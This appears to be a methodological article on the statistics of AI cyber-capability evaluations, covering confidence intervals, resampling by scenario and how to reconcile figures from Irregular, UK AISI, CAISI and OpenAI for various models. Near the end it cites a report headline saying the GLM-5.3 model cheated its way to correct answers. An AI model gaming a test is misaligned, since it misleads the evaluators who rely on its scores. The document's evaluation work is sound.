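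Uncertainty about the success rate makes the cost per success uncertain too. On one of Irregular's challenges, a model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, so the expected cost per success was $965. The rate matches one success in 24 attempts. If those were the actual numbers, the Wilson interval for the success rate would run from 0.7% to 20%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from about $200 to more than $5,000. Irregular says testers could also estimate a confidence interval for challenges that a model never solved.

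A shaded band on a chart may show the range of results rather than a confidence interval. AISI's April chart of progress on The Last Ones, for example, shades the area between the worst and best attempts. More attempts tend to widen this kind of band, because they add chances for an extreme result, whereas they narrow a confidence interval. The number of attempts also changes along the chart's lines. Claude Opus 4.5 had 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million, so a bend in its line at 10 million may partly reflect the change of sample.

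### Why more attempts don't make up for few scenarios

People usually use a published average as evidence of how the agent would do on scenarios in general, including ones the tester hasn't built. More attempts at the same scenarios give a more precise success rate for those scenarios, but they can't show how the agent would do on others.

In an invented benchmark of 11 scenarios with 10 attempts each, an agent succeeds 9, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 times. Like GPT-5.6 Sol, it solves 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once and averages 28%. The Wilson formula gives an interval of 21–37% for 31 successes in 110 attempts, but it treats the attempts as independent. Ten attempts at one scenario share the same network, flaws and objective, so they provide much less evidence about performance on scenarios in general than attempts at ten different scenarios would.

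Resampling by scenario, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap, takes this into account:

1. Draw 11 scenarios at random from the original 11, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the average success rate for the 11 drawn scenarios.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

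For the invented benchmark, the interval runs from roughly 12% to 46%, about twice as wide as the Wilson interval. Even this is likely to be somewhat too narrow because there are so few scenarios.

For AISI's narrow tasks, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of task that models can complete, and its chart shows the spread of 1,000 "hierarchical resamples of tasks/runs". The tester first redraws the tasks, then also redraws the attempts within each chosen task, so the spread reflects chance in both. On the invented benchmark, this would widen the interval only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from the differences between scenarios.

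A formula for the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, shows why:

standard error = √((*V* + *W* / *a*) / *N*)

*V* is the variance of the true completion rates across scenarios, *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the scenarios, and *a* is the number of attempts at each. Extra attempts shrink only the second term, while extra scenarios shrink both. If the agent's observed rates on the invented benchmark are its true ones, and any new scenarios vary in the same way, the results are:

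| Scenarios | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 13.9 |
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 10.0 |
| 11 | 100 | 1,100 | 9.5 |
| 44 | 10 | 440 | 5.0 |
| 110 | 1 | 110 | 4.4 |

Going from 10 attempts per scenario to 100 makes the test ten times as expensive to run but barely reduces the error. Using four times as many scenarios would halve the error. The last row is mostly theoretical, since a good scenario takes so long to build, but it shows how much more a tester learns by spreading the same 110 attempts across more scenarios.

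The right interval depends on what the tester wants to claim. A tester who only wants to describe performance on these 11 networks can keep the scenarios fixed and redraw the attempts, which gives an interval of about 22% to 34%. That interval would suit a company that had built the networks as copies of its own, but it wouldn't support a claim about how well an agent attacks corporate networks in general.

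Testers should resample the largest groups of tasks that share a design, because tasks within a group are not independent evidence. SRE-Bench, for example, derives its 262 programs to analyze from 19 originals by changing the programming language, settings and protections. The tester should therefore redraw the 19 originals and keep all versions of each together. The same applies to the several networks that *RangeFactory* builds from each attack chain.

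To compare two models on the same scenarios, a tester should repeatedly draw one set of scenarios for both models and calculate the difference between their averages on that set. An unusually hard scenario lowers both averages, so much of its effect cancels out. The interval for the difference is often much narrower than the intervals for the two averages would suggest. This method requires results for both models on every scenario, which is another reason to publish the results for each scenario.

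A simpler check is to leave out one scenario at a time. On the invented benchmark, the average falls to 22% without the easiest scenario and rises to 31% without one of the unsolved ones. AISI left out one model at a time when it estimated how quickly the length of task that models can complete was doubling. Before it added its results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

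However, resampling can't account for kinds of scenarios that are missing from the sample. AISI's narrow tasks include only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, so any resample of them also gives 100%. AISI warns that a larger sample could include long tasks that models find harder or easier than these.

The method is also of little use when there are very few scenarios. AISI had two ranges in May 2026, and drawing two from two can produce only three different averages: one range counted twice, the other counted twice, or one of each. Reporting the completion rate on each range separately, with its own interval, is more informative than averaging them.

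## When one tester reports different figures for the same model

Testers sometimes test a model again, usually to compare it with a newer one, and the two sets of figures show how stable the results are. Irregular has published two sets for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview have appeared in several versions. A figure can change by chance or because the tasks, checkpoint or test conditions changed, and testers rarely publish enough detail to show which of these was the cause.

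### GPT-5.6 Sol in July and September

Irregular published its first results for Sol in July 2026. In September, Irregular gave new figures for Sol alongside those for GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | Sol, July | Sol, September | Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| Network Attack Simulation | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability Research and Exploitation | 91% | 85% | 100% |
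| Evasion | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

CyScenarioBench had 11 scenarios in July. In September, Irregular scored Astra on 10, so Sol's 27% presumably covers the same 10. Irregular doesn't explain why it used one fewer scenario.

Dropping a scenario can change an average even if nobody runs the model again. If the scenarios had equal weight, Sol's 11 completion rates in July added up to about 308 percentage points, for an average of about 28%. Dropping a scenario that Sol never solved would have raised the average to about 31%, and dropping one that it always solved would have lowered it to about 21%. Dropping one with a completion rate of roughly 38% would give 27%, so Irregular may have recalculated the July results rather than run Sol again.

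A rerun could also explain the change. With 10 attempts at each of 11 scenarios, as in the invented benchmark above, two measurements of the same agent would typically differ by 4 or 5 points by chance. Rounding could account for a one-point difference, since 27.6% becomes 28% when rounded to the nearest whole number and 27% when rounded down.

The narrow tasks are harder to explain, because Sol's average fell in all three domains. Irregular mentions 22 challenges in both reports, so the set may be the same, although only the July report describes them as medium and hard. The likelihood of a drop this large by chance depends on the number of attempts, which Irregular doesn't give. If each domain has about seven challenges and the model attempts each one 10 times, the probability that the average across the three domains would shift by at least 5 points by chance is at most about 16%. With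 100 attempts at each, a shift that large would almost never happen by chance.

Other possible causes are a different model snapshot and different safeguards. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that its comparison values for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from earlier published values. Irregular may also have tested a later snapshot of Sol in September, but it doesn't identify which one it used. In July, it tested Sol without the deployed cyber safeguards, and it doesn't mention safeguards in September. If some were on, refusals could have lowered the scores. But a weaker snapshot or more refusals should also have lowered Sol's FrontierCyber result, which went up.

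### Why the FrontierCyber count rose

Sol's September total of 226 challenges is 29 higher than its July total. The difference could come from new challenges, devices that weren't available in July, or both.

Extra challenges alone probably don't explain the higher success rate. If Irregular kept all 197 original challenges and Sol again solved only 19 of them, it must have solved 15 of the 29 additions, or 52%, about five times its success rate in July. It seems more likely that Sol also solved some challenges it had failed before, though the additions could have been unusually easy.

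Chance may account for some of the gap between 19 of 197 and 34 of 226. If every challenge were an independent trial with the same odds of success, a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time. That figure probably overstates the role of chance, because many of the challenges must be the same in both sets.

More attempts per challenge or a better harness would also raise the count. In July, Irregular reported the result from its strongest harness, so adding a better one could raise Sol's score without any change in the model. Time may matter too, because FrontierCyber uses real products. If Irregular kept using the July version of a product while information about its flaws became public, an agent with internet access would have an easier task in September.

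Comparing results by difficulty is even riskier, because a challenge may move from one difficulty group to another between reports. Irregular predicts a challenge's difficulty before a run, then adjusts the estimate based on models' actual results. From July to September, Sol's success rate rose from 11% to 14% on easy challenges, from 13% to 15% on medium ones and from 6% to 17% on hard ones, so in September it did better on hard challenges than on easy ones.

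### Comparing GPT-6 Astra with the September figures

Sol's September figures are the right baseline for Astra. Irregular says it compared the models on the same snapshot of the FrontierCyber benchmark. It doesn't say this about the other two suites, but results published together are more likely to share tasks, harnesses and grading rules than results published two months apart.

A comparison with the July figures mixes the difference between the models with the change in Sol's own score:

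Astra in September − Sol in July = (Astra in September − Sol in September) + (Sol in September − Sol in July)

In percentage points, the three parts are:

| Test | Astra's gain over Sol in July | Astra's gain over Sol in September | Change in Sol's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | +31 | +32 | −1 |
| Network Attack Simulation | +2 | +6 | −4 |
| Vulnerability Research and Exploitation | +9 | +15 | −6 |
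| Evasion | −4 | +1 | −5 |
| FrontierCyber | +28 | +23 | +5 |

On the scenarios, it hardly matters whether Astra is compared with Sol's July or September results. On Evasion, Astra looks worse than Sol when compared with the July results and about equal when compared with the September ones. On FrontierCyber, Astra's success rate is almost four times Sol's July rate but only two and a half times Sol's September rate.

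Astra's 32-point lead on the scenarios is far larger than the few points that chance would normally produce on a fixed set. Astra also solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Sol's only published count is 7 of 11, from July. If Irregular dropped one scenario and changed nothing else, Sol's count on the remaining 10 would be 6 or 7, depending on whether Sol had solved the dropped one.

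On the narrow tasks, Sol solved all 22 at least once in July, while Astra solved 20 of 22 in September. Both of the challenges Astra didn't solve must be in Evasion, because it succeeded in every attempt in the other two domains. This doesn't show that Astra is worse at evasion, because Irregular doesn't give Sol's September count or the number of attempts.

### UK AISI's figures for GPT-5.5

AISI's results for GPT-5.5 also changed between reports. According to The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the model finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI reported 3 of 10 in May 2026, but OpenAI's July summary of AISI's tests again listed 2 of 10.

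AISI doesn't explain the difference in its May post, but chance alone could account for it. If GPT-5.5's true completion rate is 25%, two sets of 10 attempts would give different counts about four times in five. AISI may have run a second set for the May post, and OpenAI may have later used the result from the first. One of the figures could also be a mistake.

The choice of figure for GPT-5.5 still affects comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol finished the range in 7 of 10 attempts. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time with GPT-5.5 at 2 of 10, and about 18% of the time with it at 3 of 10. If both counts are correct and come from separate attempts under the same conditions, the best baseline is the combined 5 of 20, which gives a probability of about 5%.

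GPT-5.5's score on AISI's expert-level narrow tasks varied more between reports. The Decoder gives an average of 71.4%, OpenAI's July card gives 85.0% ± 11.6%, and OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5 gives 66.7%.

Neither AISI nor OpenAI explains the rise to 85.0%, but AISI appears to have changed the test. The Decoder reports expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. These match 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes in 105 attempts, which could be five attempts at each of 21 tasks. No whole number of successes in 105 attempts rounds to 85.0%, so AISI probably used a different number of tasks or attempts for that score.

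A score of 85.0% could come from, for example, 17 successes in 20 attempts or 34 in 40. Forty attempts could mean five at each of eight tasks. A 70-task subset of AISI's collection includes eight expert-level tasks, though nothing in OpenAI's card indicates that AISI used that subset for this comparison. The full collection has also grown, from 95 tasks in the press reports on GPT-5.5 to 96 in AISI's July post.

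Random variation between attempts is unlikely to explain the gap by itself. If AISI had made about 100 attempts on the same tasks each time, chance would produce a 13.6-point gap less than 2% of the time. But if AISI used different tasks, the choice of tasks could easily explain the gap. The margin of error around 85.0% extends down to 73.4%, and the earlier score has a margin too.

A larger token budget may also have helped. In the tests for AISI's May post, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest narrow tasks in every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It solved the sixth in every attempt only after AISI removed the cap. OpenAI's card doesn't give the token budget for the 85.0% result.

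Whatever the cause, 85.0% is the better baseline for GPT-5.6 Sol's 95.0%, because both scores come from the same comparison. The improvement is then 10 points, rather than the almost 24 points measured from the older 71.4%.

### UK AISI's figures for Mythos Preview

AISI attributes one change in its Mythos Preview results to a newer checkpoint. In April, AISI reported that the model had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and hadn't completed Cooling Tower. The newer checkpoint, which AISI had received by May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

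Chance could explain the different figures, even though the tests used different checkpoints. If both checkpoints had the same completion rate on each range, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 on The Last Ones would occur about 37% of the time. A split of 3 to 0 on Cooling Tower would occur about 21% of the time, assuming 10 attempts in both tests. AISI says the newer checkpoint's cyber results were stronger overall, and the improvement on both ranges supports that. But the doubling from 3 to 6 is a poor estimate of how much the model improved.

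The expert-level score fell instead, from 73% in April to the 68.6% that The Decoder and Digital Watch later reported. The newer checkpoint probably didn't cause the drop, since it was stronger. If there were 105 attempts each time, the scores would correspond to 77 and 72 successes, and chance could easily produce that difference.

A change to one task could also explain the difference, because each task contributes up to five successes. GPT-5.5's rise from 66.7% to 71.4% is consistent with this, since its successes went from 70 to 75. AISI could have replaced a task or corrected its grading between the two calculations, but it hasn't said so.

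Readers who take figures from different reports can get the ranking wrong. Mythos Preview's April score of 73% is higher than GPT-5.5's 71.4%. But in the report that compares the two models directly, GPT-5.5 leads by 71.4% to 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

### When only the grading changes

A model's score on the same tasks can change when the tester changes the scoring method. OpenAI's July score for ExploitBench was the share of milestones that a model reached across five attempts at a flaw. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code on the target.

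If five attempts together reach 12 of the 16 milestones, including code execution, the score for that flaw is 75% under the July rule and 100% under the September rule. OpenAI says the new rule and updated infrastructure slightly raised scores overall.

Scores on the same tasks may not be comparable if the grading changes. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether agents can find flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines. In September, OpenAI used the same May 2026 version as in July, although a newer one had additional tasks. But it changed the grading after finding that the public grader couldn't reliably identify the cause of a failure. An additional agent now reviews the solver's transcript and checks whether repairing the intended source files stops the submitted input from working.

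A tester that has kept the transcripts and submitted files can often apply a new grading rule to old attempts. This costs much less than running the model again, and it removes chance from the comparison because the attempts are identical. Regrading doesn't work for changes to the harness or token budget, because those could have altered what the agent did.

### How to build a fair trend line

A trend line should show changes in the models, so the tester has to keep everything else the same or measure the effect of changing it:

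1. Freeze the scenarios, harness, tools, safeguards, token budget and grading rule, and give the combination a version number. For real products, freeze the software versions and record which devices are available.
2. Rerun an older model alongside each new one, using the exact checkpoint from the original test if it is still available. Give both models the same number of attempts over the same period.
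3. When the scenarios have to change, run at least one older model and one newer model on both the old set and the new one.
4. Publish the original and new figures for the older model, with the dates, checkpoints, reason for the change, and successes and attempts on each scenario.

Older models with middling scores are the best for checking whether a test has changed. If a model fails every attempt before and after a change, its completion rate can't show whether the test became harder. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, for example, but the average number of steps it completed could still show whether that range had changed.

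A rerun is cheap compared with building a new range. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt costs $85, so 10 attempts with Opus 4.6 on each of two ranges would cost about $1,700. Access can be a bigger obstacle, because a developer may withdraw or update a closed model. If that happens, the tester can rerun the closest available version, but should mark a break in the line instead of treating the two versions as the same model.

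Testers also need to be careful when they replace easy tasks. For its internal capture-the-flag test in July, OpenAI chose 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. This is a reasonable way to find hard tasks, but testers shouldn't score the older model on the same attempts they used to choose the tasks.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the tester keeps only the tasks the model fails three times in a row. About 34 tasks remain. The model's recorded score on them is 0%, but it would solve about 30% of them on a fresh attempt. If the tester used the recorded score as the baseline, a new, equally capable model would appear about 30 points better. Rerunning the older model after choosing the tasks avoids this mistake.

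AISI already keeps part of its testing fixed. It uses the 70-task subset for historical comparisons, and it limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete is growing. Without the limit, models would succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate that length.

A frozen task set needs a harder set run alongside it before the best models reach the maximum score. In AISI's open-weight comparison, the small-budget results came from the 70-task subset and the large-budget results from all 96 tasks. Both sets of results matched the same models with each other, so neither the older task set nor the low budget caused the estimated gap.

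OpenAI has used a similar approach outside cybersecurity. After it updated some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix of the model's system card. It also added a note to the main text and a dated entry to the change log, so readers can see which test version produced each set of results.

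## Comparing figures from government and private testers

A tester can rerun an older model to check whether its own test has changed. This check is rarely possible across testers, because Irregular and AISI keep their scenarios private and each sets its own limits and grading rules. Some comparisons between them still work, and the results for three models tested in mid-2026 help show which.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's 28% and 35%

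In its July 2026 system card, OpenAI summarized tests of GPT-5.6 Sol by Irregular and AISI. On Irregular's 11 scenarios, the model's average success rate was 28%. On AISI's two ranges, it finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts but never finished Doing Life, although it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. Averaging the completion rates for AISI's ranges, 70% and 0%, gives 35%.

The 28% and 35% averages are 7 points apart, but that doesn't show that the two testers measure the same thing. Both testers also ran GPT-5.5, and their averages for it are 16 points apart. Irregular's average was 26%. On AISI's ranges, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and reached step 21 of Doing Life once, apparently without finishing, so its average is 10%.

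The 35% also depends heavily on which ranges are averaged, so it can change even when the model's skill doesn't. The Last Ones alone gives 70%, and Doing Life alone gives 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every run on Zero Energy, according to Help Net Security, and adding that range would lower the average to 23%.

Two averages this close would be partly luck even if the tests were equivalent. In the invented benchmark of 11 scenarios from the discussion of averages, the agent also averages 28%. A second tester who picked two of those scenarios at random could get any of 55 pairs, and only 14 of them average within 7 points of 28%. About three times in four, then, the second tester's figure would be further from 28% than AISI's 35% is.

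The tests differ in content, since some of Irregular's scenarios involve deceiving people and AISI's ranges start after the break-in. The token budgets may also differ, but Irregular hasn't published its own.

It is safer to look at the difference between two models that both testers ran:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular: CyScenarioBench, average success | 26% | 28% | +2 |
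| Irregular: FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 | +4 |
| AISI: The Last Ones, finished | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +50 |
| AISI: Doing Life, reached step 21 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | +20 |
| AISI: expert-level narrow tasks | 85% | 95% | +10 |

Irregular judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be on a par with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, while AISI found that it performed more strongly than GPT-5.5.

These findings can be reconciled. A model's completion rate on a single range can jump when the model becomes reliable at that attack, but an average over many scenarios dilutes the jump. If GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate rose by 50 points on one of Irregular's 11 scenarios and stayed the same on the other ten, Irregular's average would rise by only about 4.5 points. Chance may also have widened the gap on The Last Ones, since each model had only 10 attempts. The results support the conclusion that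 GPT-5.6 Sol is somewhat better than GPT-5.5 at whole attacks, but they don't establish by how much.

Irregular's and AISI's written findings agree more closely than their numbers do. Irregular found that the model still had limitations against hardened targets, and the model couldn't finish Doing Life, the more hardened of AISI's two ranges.

### Three verdicts on GLM-5.2

All three bodies tested GLM-5.2, but their main findings sound different. Irregular reported that the model solved no CyScenarioBench scenarios or FrontierCyber challenges. CAISI concluded that it was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, though significantly behind the strongest closed American models. AISI estimated that it trailed frontier closed models by 4 to 7 months.

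These statements are consistent because each tester measured something different. Irregular tested whether the model could finish an attack, and the model scored zero. CAISI ranked it against other open-weight models, and a model can be the best of that group without finishing an attack. AISI looked for the closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between release dates.

The underlying tests have more in common than the headlines:

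| Tester and test | GLM-5.2's result | Comparable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: narrow tasks, scenarios and real products | Three narrow tasks solved, no scenarios, no real products | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, all of them more reliable |
| CAISI: exploit development and capture the flag | 21.4% on ExploitBench, 39.3% on CTF-Archive | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| AISI: 70 narrow tasks | Similar to the comparison models at all four difficulty levels | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex |
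| AISI: cyber ranges | Average of 11 of 32 steps on The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 |

The percentages in the table all measure different things, but all three testers also ran Claude Opus 4.6, and all three placed GLM-5.2 near it on technical skill. Because the testers used largely different tasks, their agreement is fairly good evidence that the two models are close in technical skill. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, so CAISI's comparison implies a lag of about four months, the same as AISI's estimate from narrow tasks.

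Irregular and AISI both found GLM-5.2 weaker than Opus 4.6 on longer attacks. Irregular says Opus 4.6 performed better end to end. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Neither model finished the range, so counting only completions would have shown a tie.

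The testers differ over the cause. Irregular blames weak execution over long chains of steps. AISI says its results can't show whether a model stalls because a step is too hard or because it can't keep a long plan going. It also treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. AISI's caution seems right, given that GLM-5.2 was also less reliable in general. CAISI's report can't resolve this disagreement because its cyber tests didn't include a complete attack.

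A lag in months gives the age of the closed models that an open-weight model matches. It doesn't measure how far the open-weight model trails the best closed model today. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on CAISI's version of ExploitBench, while Claude Mythos Preview, announced about two months before GLM-5.2's release, scored 57.2%. AISI warns that the 4-to-7-month lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

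Published lags differ for other reasons too. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a combined cyber index from the research organization Epoch AI and a newer model, GLM-5.3. In December 2026, the NCSC's Peter Haigh gave a lag of 4 to 6 months and attributed the figure to AISI's reporting. These figures involve different models and benchmarks, so their order of publication is not reliable evidence of a trend. AISI's own comparison is a better guide to how the lag has changed. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025, so on its tests the lag had narrowed by mid-2026.

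### CAISI's scale for combining benchmarks

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on a chart that gives each model one cyber score. Scoring 400 points higher means having ten times the odds of solving a task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1. A model scoring 400 points higher would have odds of 10, or a 91% chance (10/11).

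Because the scale uses odds, the effect of 400 points depends on the starting point:

| Chance of solving a task | Chance after a gain of 400 points |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

The method behind the chart, item response theory, comes from the design of exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of answers. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. If model *i* has capability *θᵢ* and task *j* has difficulty *δⱼ*, the chance of success is

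*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

A model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. The odds are *e*^(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*), so a tenfold increase requires *θᵢ* to rise by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. CAISI's chart shows that rise as 400 points. With both capability *S* and difficulty *D* in points, the formula becomes

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *S*) / 400))

Benchmarks can be compared when some models have taken more than one of them. For example, suppose that within each of two benchmarks, all the tasks are equally hard. Model A solves 50% of benchmark X and 9% of benchmark Y. Its odds of solving a task are ten times lower on Y, so Y must be about 400 points harder. Model B has taken only Y and solves 50% of it. B is therefore about 400 points more capable than A, and the formula predicts that it would solve about 91% of X. CAISI applies the same principle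 but fits all the capabilities and difficulties together.

For cybersecurity, CAISI combines ExploitBench and CTF-Archive (285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges) with older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench. It can use the fitted values to estimate missing results. DeepSeek V4-Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive is an estimate from a subset of the challenges.

The model is based on the assumption that one number can describe a system's ability across all these tasks. CAISI's own results cast doubt on this. Mythos Preview beats GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57.2% to 40.7%, but GPT-5.5 wins on CTF-Archive by 70.5% to 65.6%. A single score per system can't reproduce both rankings. As a rough calculation, if all the tasks in a benchmark were equally hard, Mythos Preview would be about 276 points above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 would be about 161 points above it. On CTF-Archive, their leads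 would be about 188 and 227 points, respectively. Averaging such differences is reasonable for showing a general trend, but it hides them from readers who care mainly about one kind of attack.

Points can't be converted into completion rates for scenarios either, because none of the four benchmarks contains a whole attack. In the earlier model of a 32-step attack, a 96.3% chance of success at each step gave a completion rate of about 30%. If a 400-point gain multiplied the odds of success at every step by ten, the step rate would rise to 99.6% and the completion rate to 88%, increasing the odds of finishing about eighteenfold. A 400-point gain on short tasks could therefore bring a larger gain on a long attack, or a much smaller one if the agent still got stuck at one particular step.

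### Kimi K3 and the joint test

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) avoids some of these problems because the two institutes published one set of results. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The institutes released their findings on July 23, a week after the model came out and shortly before the planned release of its parameters. They updated the findings on August 12.

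On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. The institutes don't name the American models, but they say the most capable ones had finished the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Those counts match AISI's results for the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint and GPT-5.6 Sol.

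The gap looks larger when measured by completed attempts than by steps. Kimi K3 completed 60% as many steps as the leading American models. If those models are Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, they completed 65% of their attempts (13 of 20), while Kimi K3 completed 10%. If all three models were equally good, a difference in completed attempts this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

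The two leading American models also got further than Kimi K3 before failing. Kimi K3 completed about 170 steps across its ten attempts. Its one successful attempt accounts for 32 of them, so the other nine averaged about 15. The same calculation gives about 22 steps per failed attempt for the two American models. Kimi K3's completion rate is very uncertain, since 1 success in 10 has a 95% interval from 2% to 40%.

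Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI reported for Opus 4.6. Assuming AISI hadn't changed the range, that would put Kimi K3 about five months behind on this test. The comparison is reasonable because both results are averages from the same range with the same token limit, although they appeared in different publications.

The institutes share credit for the whole evaluation and don't say which of them ran which part. The Last Ones is AISI's range, and the 11-step figure for GLM-5.2 matches AISI's July post. CAISI had already built its own version of ExploitBench. AISI therefore most likely ran the range and CAISI ran ExploitBench, but anyone citing the results should name both.

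Kimi K3's position on CAISI's scale is less certain than those of other models. Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes ran only a few tests and derived its overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone, which covers 41 flaws in one browser's JavaScript engine. If Kimi K3 is better or worse at this work than at other cyber tasks, its overall score will be too high or too low. The institutes gave it a wider confidence interval than other models, but that interval may not fully account for the untested kinds of task.

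### ExploitBench under two scoring rules

OpenAI and CAISI both ran the public benchmark ExploitBench with the same 41 flaws and the same 16 milestones for each, but their scores aren't interchangeable. OpenAI's July score counts a milestone if any of five attempts reached it. CAISI reports the percentage of available milestones that the model reached, apparently averaged over attempts.

In the earlier example, two attempts reach eight milestones each and together cover 10 of the 16, so the score under OpenAI's rule is 63%. If the other three attempts stop at milestone 4, the average attempt reaches only 5.6 milestones, or 35%. Combining attempts never gives a lower score than averaging them, and the gap is largest for models whose results vary most between attempts.

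CAISI doesn't state how many attempts it made, but its margins of error match three attempts at each flaw, with every milestone in every attempt counted as a separate observation (3 × 41 × 16 = 1,968). GLM-5.2's score is 21.4% ± 0.9, and the other three models' margins are all ± 1.1. If CAISI had combined the attempts and used the same formula, the margin for GLM-5.2 would be about 1.6. Treating milestones as separate observations makes the margins too narrow, because an agent that can't make the engine crash won't reach most of the later milestones.

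The harnesses and limits may differ as well. CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and allowed the agent 300 messages per task. OpenAI used ExploitBench's own harness and kept the model's earlier reasoning available from turn to turn, but didn't report a message limit.

CAISI has published two slightly different scores for GLM-5.2, 21.4% in its own report and 24% in its joint assessment with AISI. New attempts or a different way of combining the attempts could explain the difference. The 24% is the right figure to compare with Kimi K3's 32%, because both come from the joint assessment.

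How far Kimi K3 appears to trail the leading models also depends on the statistic. Kimi K3 reached about a third of the milestones but never achieved arbitrary code execution, which the leading models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In September, OpenAI adopted a rule that gives full credit for a flaw once an attempt achieves code execution. Rescoring the same attempts under that rule would widen the gap, because the leading models' scores would rise and Kimi K3's would stay the same.

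### A procedure for comparing two figures

Before comparing figures from two testers, a reader should check four things:

1. **Model version.** Look for the checkpoint, the reasoning setting and the safeguards. Even an open-weight model can have several versions. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with its parameters stored in 8 bits instead of 16, as Z.ai itself seems to do, and reproduced two of the developer's non-cyber results to check that this didn't reduce performance much. For closed models, CAISI turned off the developers' external filters but left refusal training in place.
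2. **Scenario set.** A benchmark's name isn't enough. CyScenarioBench had 11 scenarios in July and 10 in September. In October, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular used 13 for GLM-5.3, which completed three at least once. That 3 of 13 can't go straight into a table beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7 of 11.
3. **Budget.** Check the limit and how the tester counts toward it. CAISI's weighted tokens give full weight to output, 23% to unique input and 2% to total input. The 500-turn attempt that AISI would count as 50.5 million tokens comes to about 2 million by CAISI's method.
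4. **Statistic.** Find out whether the figure is a completion rate, a count of scenarios solved at least once, an average number of steps or a combined score over several attempts.

If the last three match and the version is clear, the reader can compare the figures directly, with their margins of error. If they don't match, the reader should look for models that both testers ran and compare only their order or the gap between them. If the testers ran no models in common, there is usually no sound way to compare their numbers.

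Here is how some of the figures above fare:

| Figures | Scenarios or tasks | Budget | Statistic | What a reader can compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol: Irregular's 28% and AISI's 7 of 10 | Different | Irregular's unknown | Different | Each tester's ranking of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 |
| The Last Ones: Kimi K3's 17 steps and GLM-5.2's 11 | Same | Same | Same | The figures themselves |
| ExploitBench: scores from OpenAI and CAISI | Same | OpenAI's unknown | Different | Each tester's ranking of the models both ran |
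| CyScenarioBench: GLM-5.2's zero and GLM-5.3's three | Possibly different | Unknown | Same | Only that GLM-5.3 can finish some scenarios |

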